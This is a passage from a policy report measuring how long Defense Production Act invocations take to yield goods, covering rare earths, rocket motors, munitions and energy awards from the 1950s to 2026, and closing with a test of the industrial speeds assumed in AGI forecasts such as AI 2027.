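The refinery then needs time to raise its output. Rare earths are so alike that a plant separates them by passing a solution through a long series of tanks, each making it slightly purer. A fault in one tank affects those after it, and the whole line needs time to settle again. Michael Rosenthal, MP's chief operating officer, warned in November 2026 that even a minor disruption to the line can have effects for several weeks. NdPr output took more than two years to rise from 272 tons a quarter to 1,018.

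The heavy rare earths took longer still. MP has stockpiled the concentrate that contains them since late 2023, according to MP Materials (2025), so a shortage of ore did not delay the work. Its first circuits were running by the autumn of 2026, and the company expected commercial production of dysprosium and terbium before the end of the year, at least four and a half years after the Pentagon's $35 million award. The circuit is designed to process enough material for more than 200 tons of the two metals a year, according to AlphaStreet. Samarium, another rare earth used in military magnets, is not due until the first half of 2028.

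Finally, customers have to approve the product, as the military does with a new alloy. MP took most of a year to go from starting magnet production in Fort Worth to being ready to ship to GM. Customers also use up their existing stocks first and adopt the new magnets one model and one factory at a time.

Because of these stages, a Title III award is a poor guide to when minerals will arrive. An award to a refinery next to a working mine might produce material in three years, while an award for exploration might be followed by a mine in 15 years or not at all.

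### Whether slow awards are worth making

The strategic argument for these awards is that China can cut off supplies much faster than anyone else can replace them. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and samarium, and within weeks some car makers had to stop production lines for lack of magnets. Only awards made several years earlier, when the need looked less urgent, could have helped them. *As US weans from China critical minerals, mining firms see opportunity* (Oyer, 2026) reports that officials now describe Chinese dominance of these materials as a major threat to national security.

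Price is a second reason. When supplies are plentiful, even a well-run refinery outside China can lose money for years, and it may close before prices recover. Argus Media attributed low NdPr prices in 2024 to oversupply and weak demand. Such slumps discourage lenders whether or not Beijing intends them, and a price floor addresses this problem directly.

Critics answer that a project that can't attract private money is often a bad project. It may have high costs, low-grade ore or a remote site, and those problems remain even if the government considers the metal strategic. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts think DPA spending distorts markets. Federal money can also keep a weak company operating until it needs more federal money, while a better deposit elsewhere goes undeveloped. Lynas already had a working refinery in Malaysia, and for several years buying from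 it would have supplied rare earths sooner than building a new plant in Texas.

Executive Order 14241 makes it harder to identify weak projects. It told agencies to drop, where the law allows, any rule making applicants submit the disclosures that securities regulators require of mining companies. These disclosures cover basic facts such as who operates a property and what mineral rights are involved. Skipping them may save a small company weeks of paperwork, but on a project that will take ten years, that isn't worth having less information about whether the ore is there.

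The case for public money is strongest for MP Materials. Before the 2025 deal, it already had a working mine, a large private investment and a major customer, and the price floor pays only for what it produces. But with those advantages, MP would probably have built some of the capacity anyway, and the government took on a ten-year price risk to get the rest. If NdPr fell back to $47 a kilogram and the refinery reached its design rate of about 6,000 tons a year, the floor would cost close to $380 million a year.

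Funding studies puts much less money at risk. Graphite One's award cost less than two months of support at that rate. A careful study is valuable even when it shows that a mine would lose money, provided officials are then willing to stop. A study that cannot change the decision to build is hard to justify, even at a low cost. The Jervois award shows this risk, because the price of cobalt had already halted the mine when the Pentagon made the award.

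## Munitions, grid equipment and fuel, 2022 to 2026

Some of the DPA money in the Ukraine spending law of May 2022 went to missile makers. In June, President Biden signed five determinations for energy goods, with no money set aside for them. President Trump had $1 billion available when he made his own energy determinations in 2026, but by late October only one of the main projects had a published completion time.

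### Energy goods in June 2022

The five determinations of 6 June 2022 covered transformers and other grid equipment, heat pumps, solar panel parts, building insulation, and equipment for making and using hydrogen. Ten weeks later the Inflation Reduction Act provided $500 million for the DPA, and the Department of Energy put about half of it toward heat pumps.

The department selected nine heat pump projects in November 2023, offering $169 million, and offered another $63 million in February 2024. The first selections came 17 months after the determination. Contracts took longer, because a selection only opens negotiations over an award. None of these dates shows when a factory shipped anything.

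President Biden also issued a finding on the shortage of transformers, but no similar sum of DPA money followed. Utilities need transformers to change the voltage of electricity between power stations and homes, and American factories could not keep up with demand. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the Department of Energy $375 million to strengthen the domestic supply of transformers and grid components, but not as DPA money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* explains that agencies can typically carry out the Act only with funds appropriated for it. The department could use the $375 million for planning and analysis, but probably not for a Title III award. In April 2026, nearly four years after Biden's finding, President Trump signed another on the same shortage.

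### Rocket motors for Ukraine's missiles

In April 2023, 11 months after the Ukraine law, the Pentagon announced a $215.6 million agreement with Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes the solid-fuel motors that propel many American missiles. SpaceNews reported that the Ukraine law paid for it. The money was for plants in Arkansas, Alabama and Virginia, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Strengthens Supply Chain for Solid Rocket Motors*. It was meant to raise output of motors for Javelin anti-tank missiles, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and GMLRS guided artillery rockets.

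L3Harris, a defense contractor, bought Aerojet Rocketdyne later that year. Its announcements and press reports make it possible to follow the work.

| Event | Date | Months since the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon announces the agreement | April 2023 | 0 |
| Company still designing buildings, seeking permits and buying equipment | May 2024 | 13 |
| Environmental assessment finished | December 2024 | 20 |
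| Construction starts in Camden, Arkansas | February 2025 | 22 |
| Construction starts in Virginia | May 2025 | 25 |
| First order assigned to the new Camden plant | December 2025 | 32 |
| GMLRS motor plant opens in Camden | October 2026 | 42 |

More than half of the 42 months passed before construction started. Even with the money, the company had to design nearly a dozen buildings and order specialized mixers and grinders. After signing the agreement, it also decided to move production of Javelin and Stinger motors from Arkansas to Virginia, according to L3Harris' *Factories of the Future* (2024). Both sites needed a federal environmental assessment, which was finished 20 months after the agreement. L3Harris (2024) said then that it was eager to start building.

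The plant that opened in October 2026 is probably the one the DPA agreement paid for, although the two announcements give different capacity figures. L3Harris (2025) described the DPA-funded building as newly constructed and said it would let annual capacity rise by more than 30 percent. Ten months later, Singsit (2026), in *L3Harris opens Arkansas rocket motor facility to expand GMLRS output*, reported that the new plant was designed to double existing capacity. The company may have changed the baseline or added equipment. Both figures measure capacity, not output. The plant had not processed its first order by December 2025, so its first-delivery lag was at least 32 months.

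Output rose sooner at existing factories. By December 2025 L3Harris had raised GMLRS motor output by nearly 80 percent, before the new plant had handled an order. The company credited experience and better manufacturing techniques, and had reported earlier that tools and equipment bought since the agreement were already helping. The DPA money may therefore explain some of the increase, but L3Harris was also investing its own money.

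### Parts and materials for more motors

Every rocket motor needs a case, insulation, an igniter and a nozzle that can survive the exhaust, so a new motor plant is of little use unless the suppliers of those parts can expand too. Between December 2024 and April 2026 the Pentagon made nine more Title III awards for motors and their parts, worth $191 million (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the administration's new name for the Department of Defense.

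| Product | Companies | Federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Complete motors | Anduril | $58.0 million |
| Case insulation | R.E. Darling | $27.7 million |
| Safety devices that control ignition | Pacific Scientific Energetic Materials | $27.3 million |
| Nozzles | General Dynamics, Systima | $25.9 million |
| 3D-printed metal cases | Materials Resources | $25.2 million |
| Rayon and carbonized rayon for nozzles | ICF Mercantile, Americarb | $21.9 million |
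| Other motor components | SPARC Research | $5.1 million |

The smaller awards may matter as much as the big ones. Rocket motor makers line nozzles with a heat-resistant material made from a special rayon, and ICF Mercantile's $9.3 million award is meant to establish the first domestic source of that rayon. A priority rating could not have secured a domestic supply, because no American supplier made the rayon.

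The announcement gives no completion dates or production rates, so only the contract awards can be dated. The awards to Systima and R.E. Darling were made on 30 September 2025, the day the Act's powers expired, but the lapse did not affect awards already made. The Department of War announced them after the government shutdown.

The Pentagon also had larger sums from outside the Act. In January 2026 it agreed to invest $1 billion in L3Harris's missile business through the Industrial Base Analysis and Sustainment program, which had also funded heavy rare earths at MP Materials. The investment was more than five times the combined value of the nine Title III awards.

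### The munitions memorandum of June 2026

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, used up missiles faster than factories could replace them. The Deep Dive's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act Amid Munitions Production Crisis* cites an April analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which concluded that the United States might have used more than half its stock of four critical munitions, including Tomahawk cruise missiles. The White House met the heads of the largest arms makers in March. *White House to meet defense firms to talk about ramping up production* (Stone, 2026) reported plans for a second meeting in June, but the White House postponed it because of developments in the war.

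In a memorandum signed on 11 June and printed in the Federal Register (2026), Trump found that limited capacity, fragile supply chains and slow-to-make parts might threaten the national defense. He gave the Secretary of War the president's authority under section 708 to set up voluntary agreements and plans of action with industry.

The memorandum is meant to let competitors talk to each other. It does not order missiles or provide money. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for industrial base policy, said it would let suppliers "essentially collude" without breaking antitrust law (Roque 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). The antitrust protection covers only actions taken to develop or carry out an agreement that meets the Act's conditions. The Department of Energy's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708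 of the Defense Production Act* (2025) had already set out similar rules for energy companies.

Suppose two missile makers buy igniters from the same firm, which can make 1,000 a month. Each plans to expand and expects to receive 800 a month. If they keep their plans secret, they may not discover the shortage until deliveries fall behind. Under a voluntary agreement, they could compare schedules with Pentagon officials present, see that they will be 600 short each month, and agree on how to test and approve a second supplier. They would still have only 1,000 igniters a month until someone paid for that supplier's equipment.

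The example is close to the real problem, since Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) lists igniters among the most constrained parts, along with solid rocket motors and guidance systems. Edwards's *Michael Cadenazzi* (2026) reports that Cadenazzi wanted companies to discuss workers, engineering, materials, electronics and the approval of new parts. Sharing test results might save months if each missile maker would otherwise repeat the same tests on the same component.

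It is less clear how much the agreements would add to the Pentagon's existing talks with contractors, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) noted that the memorandum did not explain this. Cadenazzi had sought the authority for nine months before Trump signed. The Pentagon then still had to meet the Act's consultation and approval requirements, which had helped delay FEMA's agreement in 2020. No munitions agreement appears to have been announced by early December, almost six months after the finding.

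### Missile orders and production rates

The main plans to make more interceptors predate the June memorandum. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon announced seven-year framework agreements to increase production of two types. Output of the PAC-3 MSE, which the Patriot system fires at aircraft and missiles, was to rise from about 600 a year to 2,000. Output of THAAD interceptors, which hit ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, was to rise from 96 a year to 400.

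Suppliers have since received orders and started building. In June, L3Harris began work on two buildings for PAC-3 motors in Camden (Singsit, *L3Harris breaks ground on new PAC-3 propulsion facilities in Arkansas*, 2026). If construction takes as long as it did for the GMLRS plant, they will open in early 2028. The company won a $6 billion, seven-year contract for THAAD propulsion in late September (SatNews, *L3Harris Awarded $6 Billion Seven-Year Contract to Expand THAAD Missile Defense Propulsion*, 2026) and a $250 million follow-on order from Lockheed Martin in October (dpa-AFX, *L3Harris Wins $250 Mln Rocket Motor Contract*, 2026).

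New competitors are further behind. On 29 September, Avio USA, the American arm of an Italian rocket company, started building a plant in Virginia that is meant to make thousands of motors a year.

None of these contracts required a voluntary agreement, and most of the extra output is years away. Long-term orders probably do more to persuade suppliers to expand production than permission to talk to each other does. The MRAP makers also needed firm orders in 2007, but they were assembling trucks, so they did not need new buildings designed for explosives.

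The Pentagon requested $5.6 billion of DPA money for missiles and munitions in fiscal 2027, about 29 times the value of the nine motor awards. Nearly all of its $30.4 billion total DPA request depends on Congress passing another special budget bill. Judging by the Camden plant, new factories funded in 2027 would open around 2030.

### An oil field in California

The Act's first prominent energy use during the Iran war came in March 2026, when the administration invoked it to overcome a legal obstacle to restarting Sable Offshore's oil operations in California. A pipeline spill near Santa Barbara had stopped production there in 2015. The Department of Energy put the facility's capacity at about 50,000 barrels a day, according to WCBM's *Trump invokes Defense Production Act as war with Iran disrupts oil markets*. That is about 0.25 percent of the 20 million barrels that normally pass through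 the Strait of Hormuz each day.

A field with wells and a pipeline already in place could produce oil much sooner than a new one. But California had fought the restart, and money could not settle that dispute. The administration argued that the Act let the president override state law, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *White House signals it could use wartime law* (2026). In May the law firm Bracewell (2026) called the legality of what appears to be the same invocation unresolved. The Act could save years on projects stuck at the permit stage if courts accept the argument, but a company that relied on the order could have to stop again if they reject it.

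### One billion dollars for energy

Congress appropriated $1 billion for the Act in the budget law of July 2025, available until 30 September 2027. Roll Call reports that Republican lawmakers and the White House intended the money for fossil fuel projects, but that budget rules kept them from writing this into the law.

The Department of Energy could not use this money immediately. An executive order in March 2026 widened the energy secretary's DPA powers, and on 20 April Trump signed five determinations covering:

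- natural gas;
- coal;
- petroleum;
- grid equipment;
- other large energy projects.

A White House official said the department needed the findings to spend the money, according to Axios' *Trump invokes Cold War law in move to boost energy supply* (2026). A lag counted from April excludes the more than nine months between the appropriation and the findings.

The table shows the main uses of the Act for energy that followed.

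| Project | Announced in 2026 | Federal money | Expected result | Promised completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | By June | Up to $425 million | More reliable supply | None given |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | By June | Up to $75 million | More exports | None given |
| Delek refinery in Tyler, Texas | 13 October | Not stated | Larger capacity | None given |
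| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | Mid-October | Up to $50 million | 290 megawatts of transmission capacity | Two years |
| Constitution Pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | 19 October | $42 million | 125-mile gas pipeline | None given |
| Refineries across the country | 22 October | Up to $150 million | "Millions of gallons per day" | None given |

The stated amounts total up to $742 million. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the deal with MP Materials may also have used some of the $1 billion, so less than $258 million could be left for everything else. The group also doubts that the government could pursue gas, coal, petroleum and grid equipment all at once without more staff and money.

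The power line project has the clearest schedule. The utility Appalachian Power expects to receive $40 million to upgrade 14 miles of line around Lynchburg, Virginia. If the work takes two years from the announcement, it would finish in October 2028, about 30 months after the April determination. The utility already has customers and a line to upgrade, but it will need equipment from a grid supply chain that the president has declared inadequate.

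The Constitution Pipeline's completion date is much harder to predict. Its developer dropped the project in 2020 after New York refused a water permit, and state officials still oppose it. The $42 million can pay for engineering or materials, but Title III funding does not replace the missing state permit. A lawsuit could easily take longer than construction.

### The October fuel memorandum

Fuel prices were still high on October 22, when Trump signed another memorandum on petroleum. It authorized the Secretary of War to use the Act's financial tools but named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The same day, the administration announced up to $150 million for refineries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) cites the April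 petroleum determination as its basis. The department had therefore had both the money and the determination for six months and was still choosing recipients.

The promised "millions of gallons per day" would be a small addition to American refining capacity, which is roughly 18 million barrels, or 756 million gallons, a day. An extra 5 million gallons would add less than 1 percent. The Tyler refinery's 74,000 barrels a day come to about 3.1 million gallons, at 42 gallons a barrel, according to the capacity figure in Enerdata's *The US administration plans to expand 74 kb/d Delek refinery in Texas* (2026).

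In the headline of its announcement, the department promised to restart a refinery, but the text did not identify it. IANS's *US plans $150 million boost for refinery capacity* (2026) reported that the department also gave no precise capacity figure or schedule. Experts were skeptical that the plan would raise output and lower prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). They had good reason to be, since refiners need time to order and install equipment, and world markets largely set the price of fuel.

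Title I could change the supply of particular fuels sooner. Bracewell advised refiners that officials might require them to make more diesel or jet fuel. A refinery can shift some of its output between products without new construction, so the military could get the fuel within weeks. Motorists would then have less gasoline, or pay more for it, unless the refinery could also process more crude.

### Awards before an election

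The October announcements came less than a month before the midterm elections of 3 November, and several were made alongside Republican candidates in contested races. Roll Call matched the events with race ratings from Inside Elections, a nonpartisan forecaster. Representative Mike Lawler, whose race was rated a toss-up, joined the energy and interior secretaries for the pipeline announcement. Vice President JD Vance announced the Tyler refinery expansion while campaigning for Ken Paxton, whose Texas Senate race was also rated a toss-up. Representative John McGuire, whose Virginia seat was rated likely to stay Republican, attended the power line event.

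Critics had accused the administration of favoritism since the spring. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen called the April determinations an "unprecedented abuse" of the Act (quoted in NationofChange, *Trump invokes wartime powers to expand fossil fuel production*, 2026). The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive research group, noted that Sable's chief executive was a longtime contributor to Trump's campaigns and that the company's market value had fallen from about $3.2 billion to $600 million before the order.

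Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the coal awards by saying they would strengthen energy security and supply chains, and Vance said more fuel from Tyler would cut transport costs and help supply the military. Moneywise's *Critics slam Trump for using wartime power to boost energy production* noted that Biden had also used the Act for his own energy priorities in 2022. Some members of Congress had objected to that too, according to the Congressional Research Service.

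The administration's reasons could justify the projects without explaining the timing of the announcements. There is stronger evidence that officials timed and staged the events for the campaign than that they chose the projects for it. The administration had wanted the Constitution Pipeline well before October, and the coal money went to plants in various states months earlier. Showing that electoral interests decided the awards would require comparing the winners with the applicants the department turned down. Vance announced the Tyler expansion before the administration had given an amount or a detailed plan, so 13 October can't count as a contract date.

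## Comparing the lags and judging what the Act contributed

Most of the 2026 energy awards have no completion date, so it is too early to say how fast they will work. Fourteen better-documented uses of the Act can be compared using the same measures of time. They fall into four groups, depending on what existed when officials acted: goods already in production, existing designs that had to move to new or larger production lines, products that needed new plants, and products that needed a new mine or process.

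### Fourteen cases on one set of clocks

The lags below are measured from the date the Act was invoked. An asterisk marks lags measured from the contract or its announcement instead, because the invocation date is unclear or the power had already been in use for years. Nadia Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, published by the Hudson Institute, reports that aluminum output reached 1.5 million tons a year by 1954, which fills one gap in the Korean War record.

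| Case | Power used | Starting condition | Contract lag | First-delivery lag | Volume lag | Confidence in dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M imported respirators, 2020 | Title I | In production | 13 days | Unknown | 161 days or less | Medium |
| Philips ventilators, 2020 | Title I | In production | 5 days | Probably 59 days or less | Canceled after 12,300 of 43,000 | Medium |
| MRAP vehicles, 2007 | Title I | Existing design, larger lines | Before the rating | Before the rating | 6 months to 1,000 a month | High |
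| GM ventilators, 2020 | Title I | Existing design, new line | 12 days | 21 days | 157 days | High |
| Ford and GE ventilators, 2020 | Title I | Existing design, new line | 12 days | About 5 weeks or less | About 150 days | Medium |
| American respirator lines, 2020 | Title III | Existing design, new lines | 5 days or less | About 2 months planned at 3M | Most within about 13 months | Low |
| Military aircraft, 1950 | Titles I and III, plus tax relief | New and retooled plants | Many contracts | Already in production | More than 37 months to peak | Medium |
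| Aluminum, 1950 | Title III, plus tax relief | New plants | Many contracts | Unknown | 40 to 51 months | Low |
| Heat pumps, 2022 | Title III | New or larger plants | More than 17 months | Unknown | Unknown | Medium |
| GMLRS rocket motors, 2023 | Title III | New plant | – | At least 32 months* | Unknown; plant opened after 42 months* | Medium |
| Riddle nickel, 1953 | Title III | New mine and smelter | – | About 18 months* | Full order planned for about 9 years* | High for first output |
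| Parachute Creek shale oil, 1981 | Title III | New process | – | Nearly 65 months* | Never reached | High |
| Mountain Pass rare earths, 2019 | Title III | New refinery at a working mine | 16 months | About 4 years | More than 7 years so far | Medium |
| Battery minerals, 2022 | Title III | New or reopened mines | More than 14 months | No minerals by 2025 | Not reached | Medium |

Factories that already made the product, or could copy a working design, reached volume production in between five months and a little over a year. Riddle is the only new plant or mine in the table known to have delivered anything within two years of its contract. The table omits the glove and rubber plants of 2021 because relief laws paid for them, and including them would make new plants look worse.

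### What explains the difference

What the country could already make predicts the lag better than the title does. Title I looks faster than Title III in the table, but officials used Title I alone only where production already existed, so the table can't separate the effect of the title from that of the starting point. The respirator lines had Title III money and a familiar product, and they took months instead of years. The glove plants had no Title III money and still ran into years of delay.

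Money was necessary in nearly every case, but it was not the only thing that determined how quickly goods were produced. The rocket motor maker had its agreement in April 2023 but did not start building for 22 months. Money also takes time to reach a contract. Pentagon officials told Russell that they struggled to make awards on time because they had to work through the Air Force, which has limited contracting staff. Extra appropriations often arrived late in the fiscal year, and stopgap budgets delayed new awards.

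Shortages of inputs, such as MRAP tires and parts for Ford's ventilators, explain many of the disappointments among the faster cases. Imports are a particular weakness. Michael Cecire (2025), in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, writes that rated orders for protective equipment often went unfilled because supply chains ran through countries such as China, which had temporarily banned exports.

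Regulation matters most for mines and for plants that handle dangerous materials. The environmental assessment for the rocket motor sites ended 20 months after the agreement, and construction of the Arkansas plant then took about 20 months more. Waiving the assessment would have saved less time than the assessment took, because the company was designing buildings and ordering machines during it. American Compass' *Using the Defense Production Act to support U.S. critical mineral development*, which favors Title III financing for mines, attributes undeveloped deposits to both regulation and "unattractive economics," and faster permits would fix only the regulatory problem.

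Urgency mainly shortened the wait for contracts, which took two weeks or less in the pandemic cases and 14 months or more for heat pumps and minerals. It shortened construction much less, as the aluminum program shows. At Mountain Pass, where the first refined material took about four years, a 12-day contract lag would have saved 15 or 16 months at most.

There are few estimates of how much time the Act itself saved. The order to GM probably saved a week or so, and the Pentagon forecast that two respirator makers would save three and six months. A company that received Title III money told GAO that securing a source for an engine part would have taken more than twice as long without it. The Pentagon was defending its spending and the company had benefited from it, so their estimates are more likely to be too high than too low.

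### Why the cases are a biased sample

Presidents tend to invoke the Act where shortages are worst. Suppose ten goods run short. Without the Act, supplies of five would recover in six months, and supplies of the other five would take three years. The president invokes the Act for the slow five, which cuts their recovery to two years. Someone comparing the two groups would find that supplies of goods under the Act took four times as long to recover, even though the Act saved a year on each.

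The bias can also make the Act look more effective than it was. Officials often step in when alarm is greatest, by which time other producers may already be expanding and demand may be about to fall. Ventilator supply would have improved in the summer of 2020 even without an order to GM. Agencies also announce awards and factory openings more readily than cancellations. Reporters and auditors partly correct for this, since they give more attention to failures, such as an empty rubber plant, than to factories that opened on time.

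Completed projects are also a biased sample. If half of all awards take two years and half take six, an auditor who checks four years after the awards will find only the two-year projects finished and calculate an average of two years, when the average for all awards is four.

### What GAO found across Title III

GAO's review of fiscal years 2018 to 2024 covers the whole Title III portfolio, so it isn't biased toward famous cases. The 222 investments, worth about $3.2 billion, went to at least 182 companies. The Pentagon made 208 of the investments.

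| Purpose | Federal money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Aid to companies in hardship during the pandemic | $730 million | 23% |
| Strategic, critical and advanced materials | $666 million | 21% |
| Electronics | $388 million | 12% |
| Chemicals | $316 million | 10% |
| Heat pumps | $250 million | 8% |
| Missiles and munitions | $247 million | 8% |
| Health resources | $234 million | 7% |
| Space | $129 million | 4% |
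| Everything else | $243 million | 8% |

The largest item was aid to struggling companies. This aid may have been worthwhile, because a supplier that closes can take years to replace, but it has no delivery date for new goods.

Of the 222 investments, 85 were complete by November 2024, 130 were still under way, and seven were canceled or of undisclosed status. The Pentagon gave GAO outcomes for 74 of the completed ones. Nearly two-thirds of those 74 had only sustained existing capacity, according to Russell. That leaves about 25 to 30 investments that had demonstrably expanded capacity or created a new domestic source by then. Many of the 130 unfinished projects may still do so.

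These figures don't show how fast Title III works. GAO did not publish planned and actual dates for each investment, and a completed contract doesn't mean that a factory is running at its planned rate. The Pentagon follows some projects for up to five years after the contract ends, but it doesn't track them consistently after that. A plant could open on time and close before the next emergency without the closure appearing in the totals.

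The only Title III loan of those years was $410 million to a company expanding its production of vaccines and critical medicines, and a single loan can't show how long loans usually take. GAO asked the International Development Finance Corporation, which helped make the loan, to plan an evaluation of the loan program's overall effectiveness. The corporation declined, saying that the Pentagon or HHS was better placed to do so.

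Title I is even harder to assess. Officials from FEMA, which coordinates the Act across the government, told GAO that agencies can generally track when they place a rating but can't see whether the supplier had to move other orders to meet it.

### How much money is available

The Congressional Research Service counts $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Act since fiscal 2020, all from five laws. Annual defense acts provided additional money, so the true total is probably higher. The $13.1 billion is also a poor measure of investment in factories, because it includes $10 billion from the 2021 pandemic relief law that could pay for medical supplies as well as the capacity to make them.

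Taxpayers for Common Sense, which counts the money for Title III separately, puts it at $952 million over fiscal years 2010 to 2019, or about $95 million a year, and at least $4.4 billion over the next six years, or more than $730 million a year.

The Pentagon is unlikely to get most of the $30.4 billion it requested for fiscal 2027, because nearly all of it depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget bill that can pass the Senate without Democratic votes. Appropriators in both chambers had warned that relying on such a bill was a "big risk" to the Pentagon's priorities, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Offer Skepticism On $350B Defense Reconciliation Plan*. On 23 November, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, said Congress had run out of time to pass one (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

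The ordinary House spending bill would provide a little over $2.9 billion for the Act, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the request, but this one-year amount is nearly as much as agencies invested under Title III over seven years. Agencies might not be able to spend it quickly. Schadlow cites a point in fiscal 2025 when officials had committed only about 18 percent of $2 billion.

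### The case for a stronger program

Schadlow accepts that the Act's record is mixed. She argues that agencies have used it to fill gaps in emergencies without a plan for building lasting capacity, and that no comprehensive study has measured its effect on the defense industry. She proposes a narrower program focused on military needs, with better tools and faster decisions.

Her best point is that a grant helps a company buy machines, while a purchase commitment also gives it a customer. Yet a snapshot of fiscal 2025 awards contained 28 grants and no loans, guarantees, purchases or purchase commitments. GAO called commitments "rarely employed" as early as 1987. One obstacle is that a promise to buy output over several years needs money that remains available for that long, and Congress often puts money for the Act in accounts that expire.

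The failed glove plants, which had federal money but too few buyers, support her argument. The surplus metal that purchase commitments left in Cold War stockpiles counts against it. A modern program would therefore need limits on quantity and price, and officials willing to let a commitment end.

Schadlow also wants published deadlines for awards, and she quotes an expert who proposes three months for most decisions. She would pair money with permit timelines and have a public dashboard show the number of motors, hulls and trained workers instead of dollars spent. A three-month deadline could cut the contract lag for minerals or heat pumps by about a year, but it would not make a refinery easier to build.

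Experienced staff probably help as well. HHS officials found their first request for a presidential determination slow and difficult, and they expect the next to go faster. Cecire suggests a more permanent structure for coordinating the agencies. In Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*, Joel Dodge recommends turning the Defense Production Act Committee into a real planning body. The government has been slow to take even smaller steps. A recommendation that FEMA collect and share lessons from past Title III awards is still open, according to GAO's summary of its 2025 review.

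### The case against

Taxpayers for Common Sense makes a milder version of Grabow's complaint about subsidies for favored industries. It says an emergency measure has become a standing framework for subsidies, which raises questions about when and how agencies should use it. Cecire answers that the 1950 Act always reached into the civilian economy, so broad use may be closer to its original purpose than decades of narrow military use. Cecire's reading of the history is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular heat pump factory or coal terminal deserves funding.

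A harder objection for supporters is that many awards may change little. A subsidy speeds up production only if the company would not have built in time without it. The new capacity lasts only if the company can sell its output afterward or the government keeps paying. Projects that meet both conditions may be fairly rare. The Center Square points to a contradiction in Pentagon policy. The department asked Congress to approve a model in which contractors pay for their own expansion, while it was giving out $191 million in Title III awards for rocket motors. Taxpayers paid most of the $4 billion spent on the Pentagon's Title III projects between fiscal 2018 and 2024, and companies paid about 28 percent.

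Supporters can reply that private investors have little reason to pay for capacity that stands idle until a war. A company that makes a part for one missile has one real customer, and carmakers won't pay extra for magnets every year to protect the Pentagon from an embargo. This argument is strong for rocket motors and rare earths but much weaker for gasoline, which has millions of buyers and a world market.

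Critics also worry about favoritism. Public Citizen's *Mining Billions in the Dark* quotes a warning from the Republican-led House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon's mineral financing has a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption." The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Congress that the March 2025 minerals order had largely shielded such deals from congressional scrutiny. POGO (2026) also noted that the inspectors general of several agencies involved had been fired. Lighter scrutiny can shorten the contract lag, but it also raises the risk of funding a project that never produces anything.

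The dates support the critics on building new industries once a shortage has begun, because most such plants open after the emergency that justified them. The dates also support Schadlow on preparation, because advance contracts and trained officials save time that no one can recover later.

### Questions to ask about a new invocation

1. **What does the document do?** A finding or a delegation of power orders no goods. Look for a signed contract with a quantity and delivery dates.
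2. **Is there money that the agency can spend now?** A budget request is not an appropriation, and a stopgap law may bar new production.
3. **Does anyone already make the product?** Find the current monthly output, then use the nearest group of cases in the table as a first estimate.
4. **Which input is scarcest?** If every buyer has a priority rating, or the input comes from abroad, another rating will do little.
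5. **Which permits and tests remain?** Check whether the Act can waive any of them and whether a court might disagree.
6. **What had the company planned before the announcement?** Subtract that output before crediting the Act.
7. **Who will buy the product after the emergency?** Without an answer, count the new capacity as temporary.

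## Testing the speed assumed in AGI scenarios

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some forecasts of AGI describe governments and AI companies remaking heavy industry within months. In the best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the president uses the DPA to concentrate the country's computing power in one company, and new factories later turn out a million robots a month. The history of the Act supports the idea of redirecting computing power quickly much more strongly than the idea of building new factories quickly.

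### What the scenarios assume

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In August 2027 of the story, White House officials draw up a plan to use the DPA to take data centers from OpenBrain's rivals and give them to OpenBrain. *AI 2027* concedes in a footnote that this would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the rivals' chief executives resisted.

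In the "slowdown" ending, the president carries out a softer version in November 2027. He uses the Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 percent. The rival executives have agreed to this beforehand. They accept token payments, don't sue and get positions in the merged organization.

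In both endings of *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, exempt from the usual red tape. In the slowdown ending, they announce the zones in February, and OpenBrain begins buying and converting car factories. Output of robots and related machines is on course to reach a million units a month by the middle of the year. In the "race" ending, it reaches that rate by the end of the year. *AI 2027* does not attribute the zones or the factories to the DPA, so the Act's record tests them only indirectly.

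*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner 2024), an earlier long essay by a former OpenAI employee, deals more with electricity than with robots. It projected that the largest AI training cluster, a group of chips run as one machine, would draw about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost more than $1 trillion and use about a fifth of current American electricity generation. Aschenbrenner saw natural gas as the obvious source of power, and environmental review, permits and utility regulation as the main obstacles. He also expected Washington to start a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

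In July 2025, *AI 2027* added a year and a half to its median forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best engineers at AI companies. In November it explained that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI and that its median dates were somewhat later. In December it corrected a graph and noted that one author's median for the coder had been 2030. These changes affect when the industrial part of the story would begin, but not how long it takes to convert a factory.

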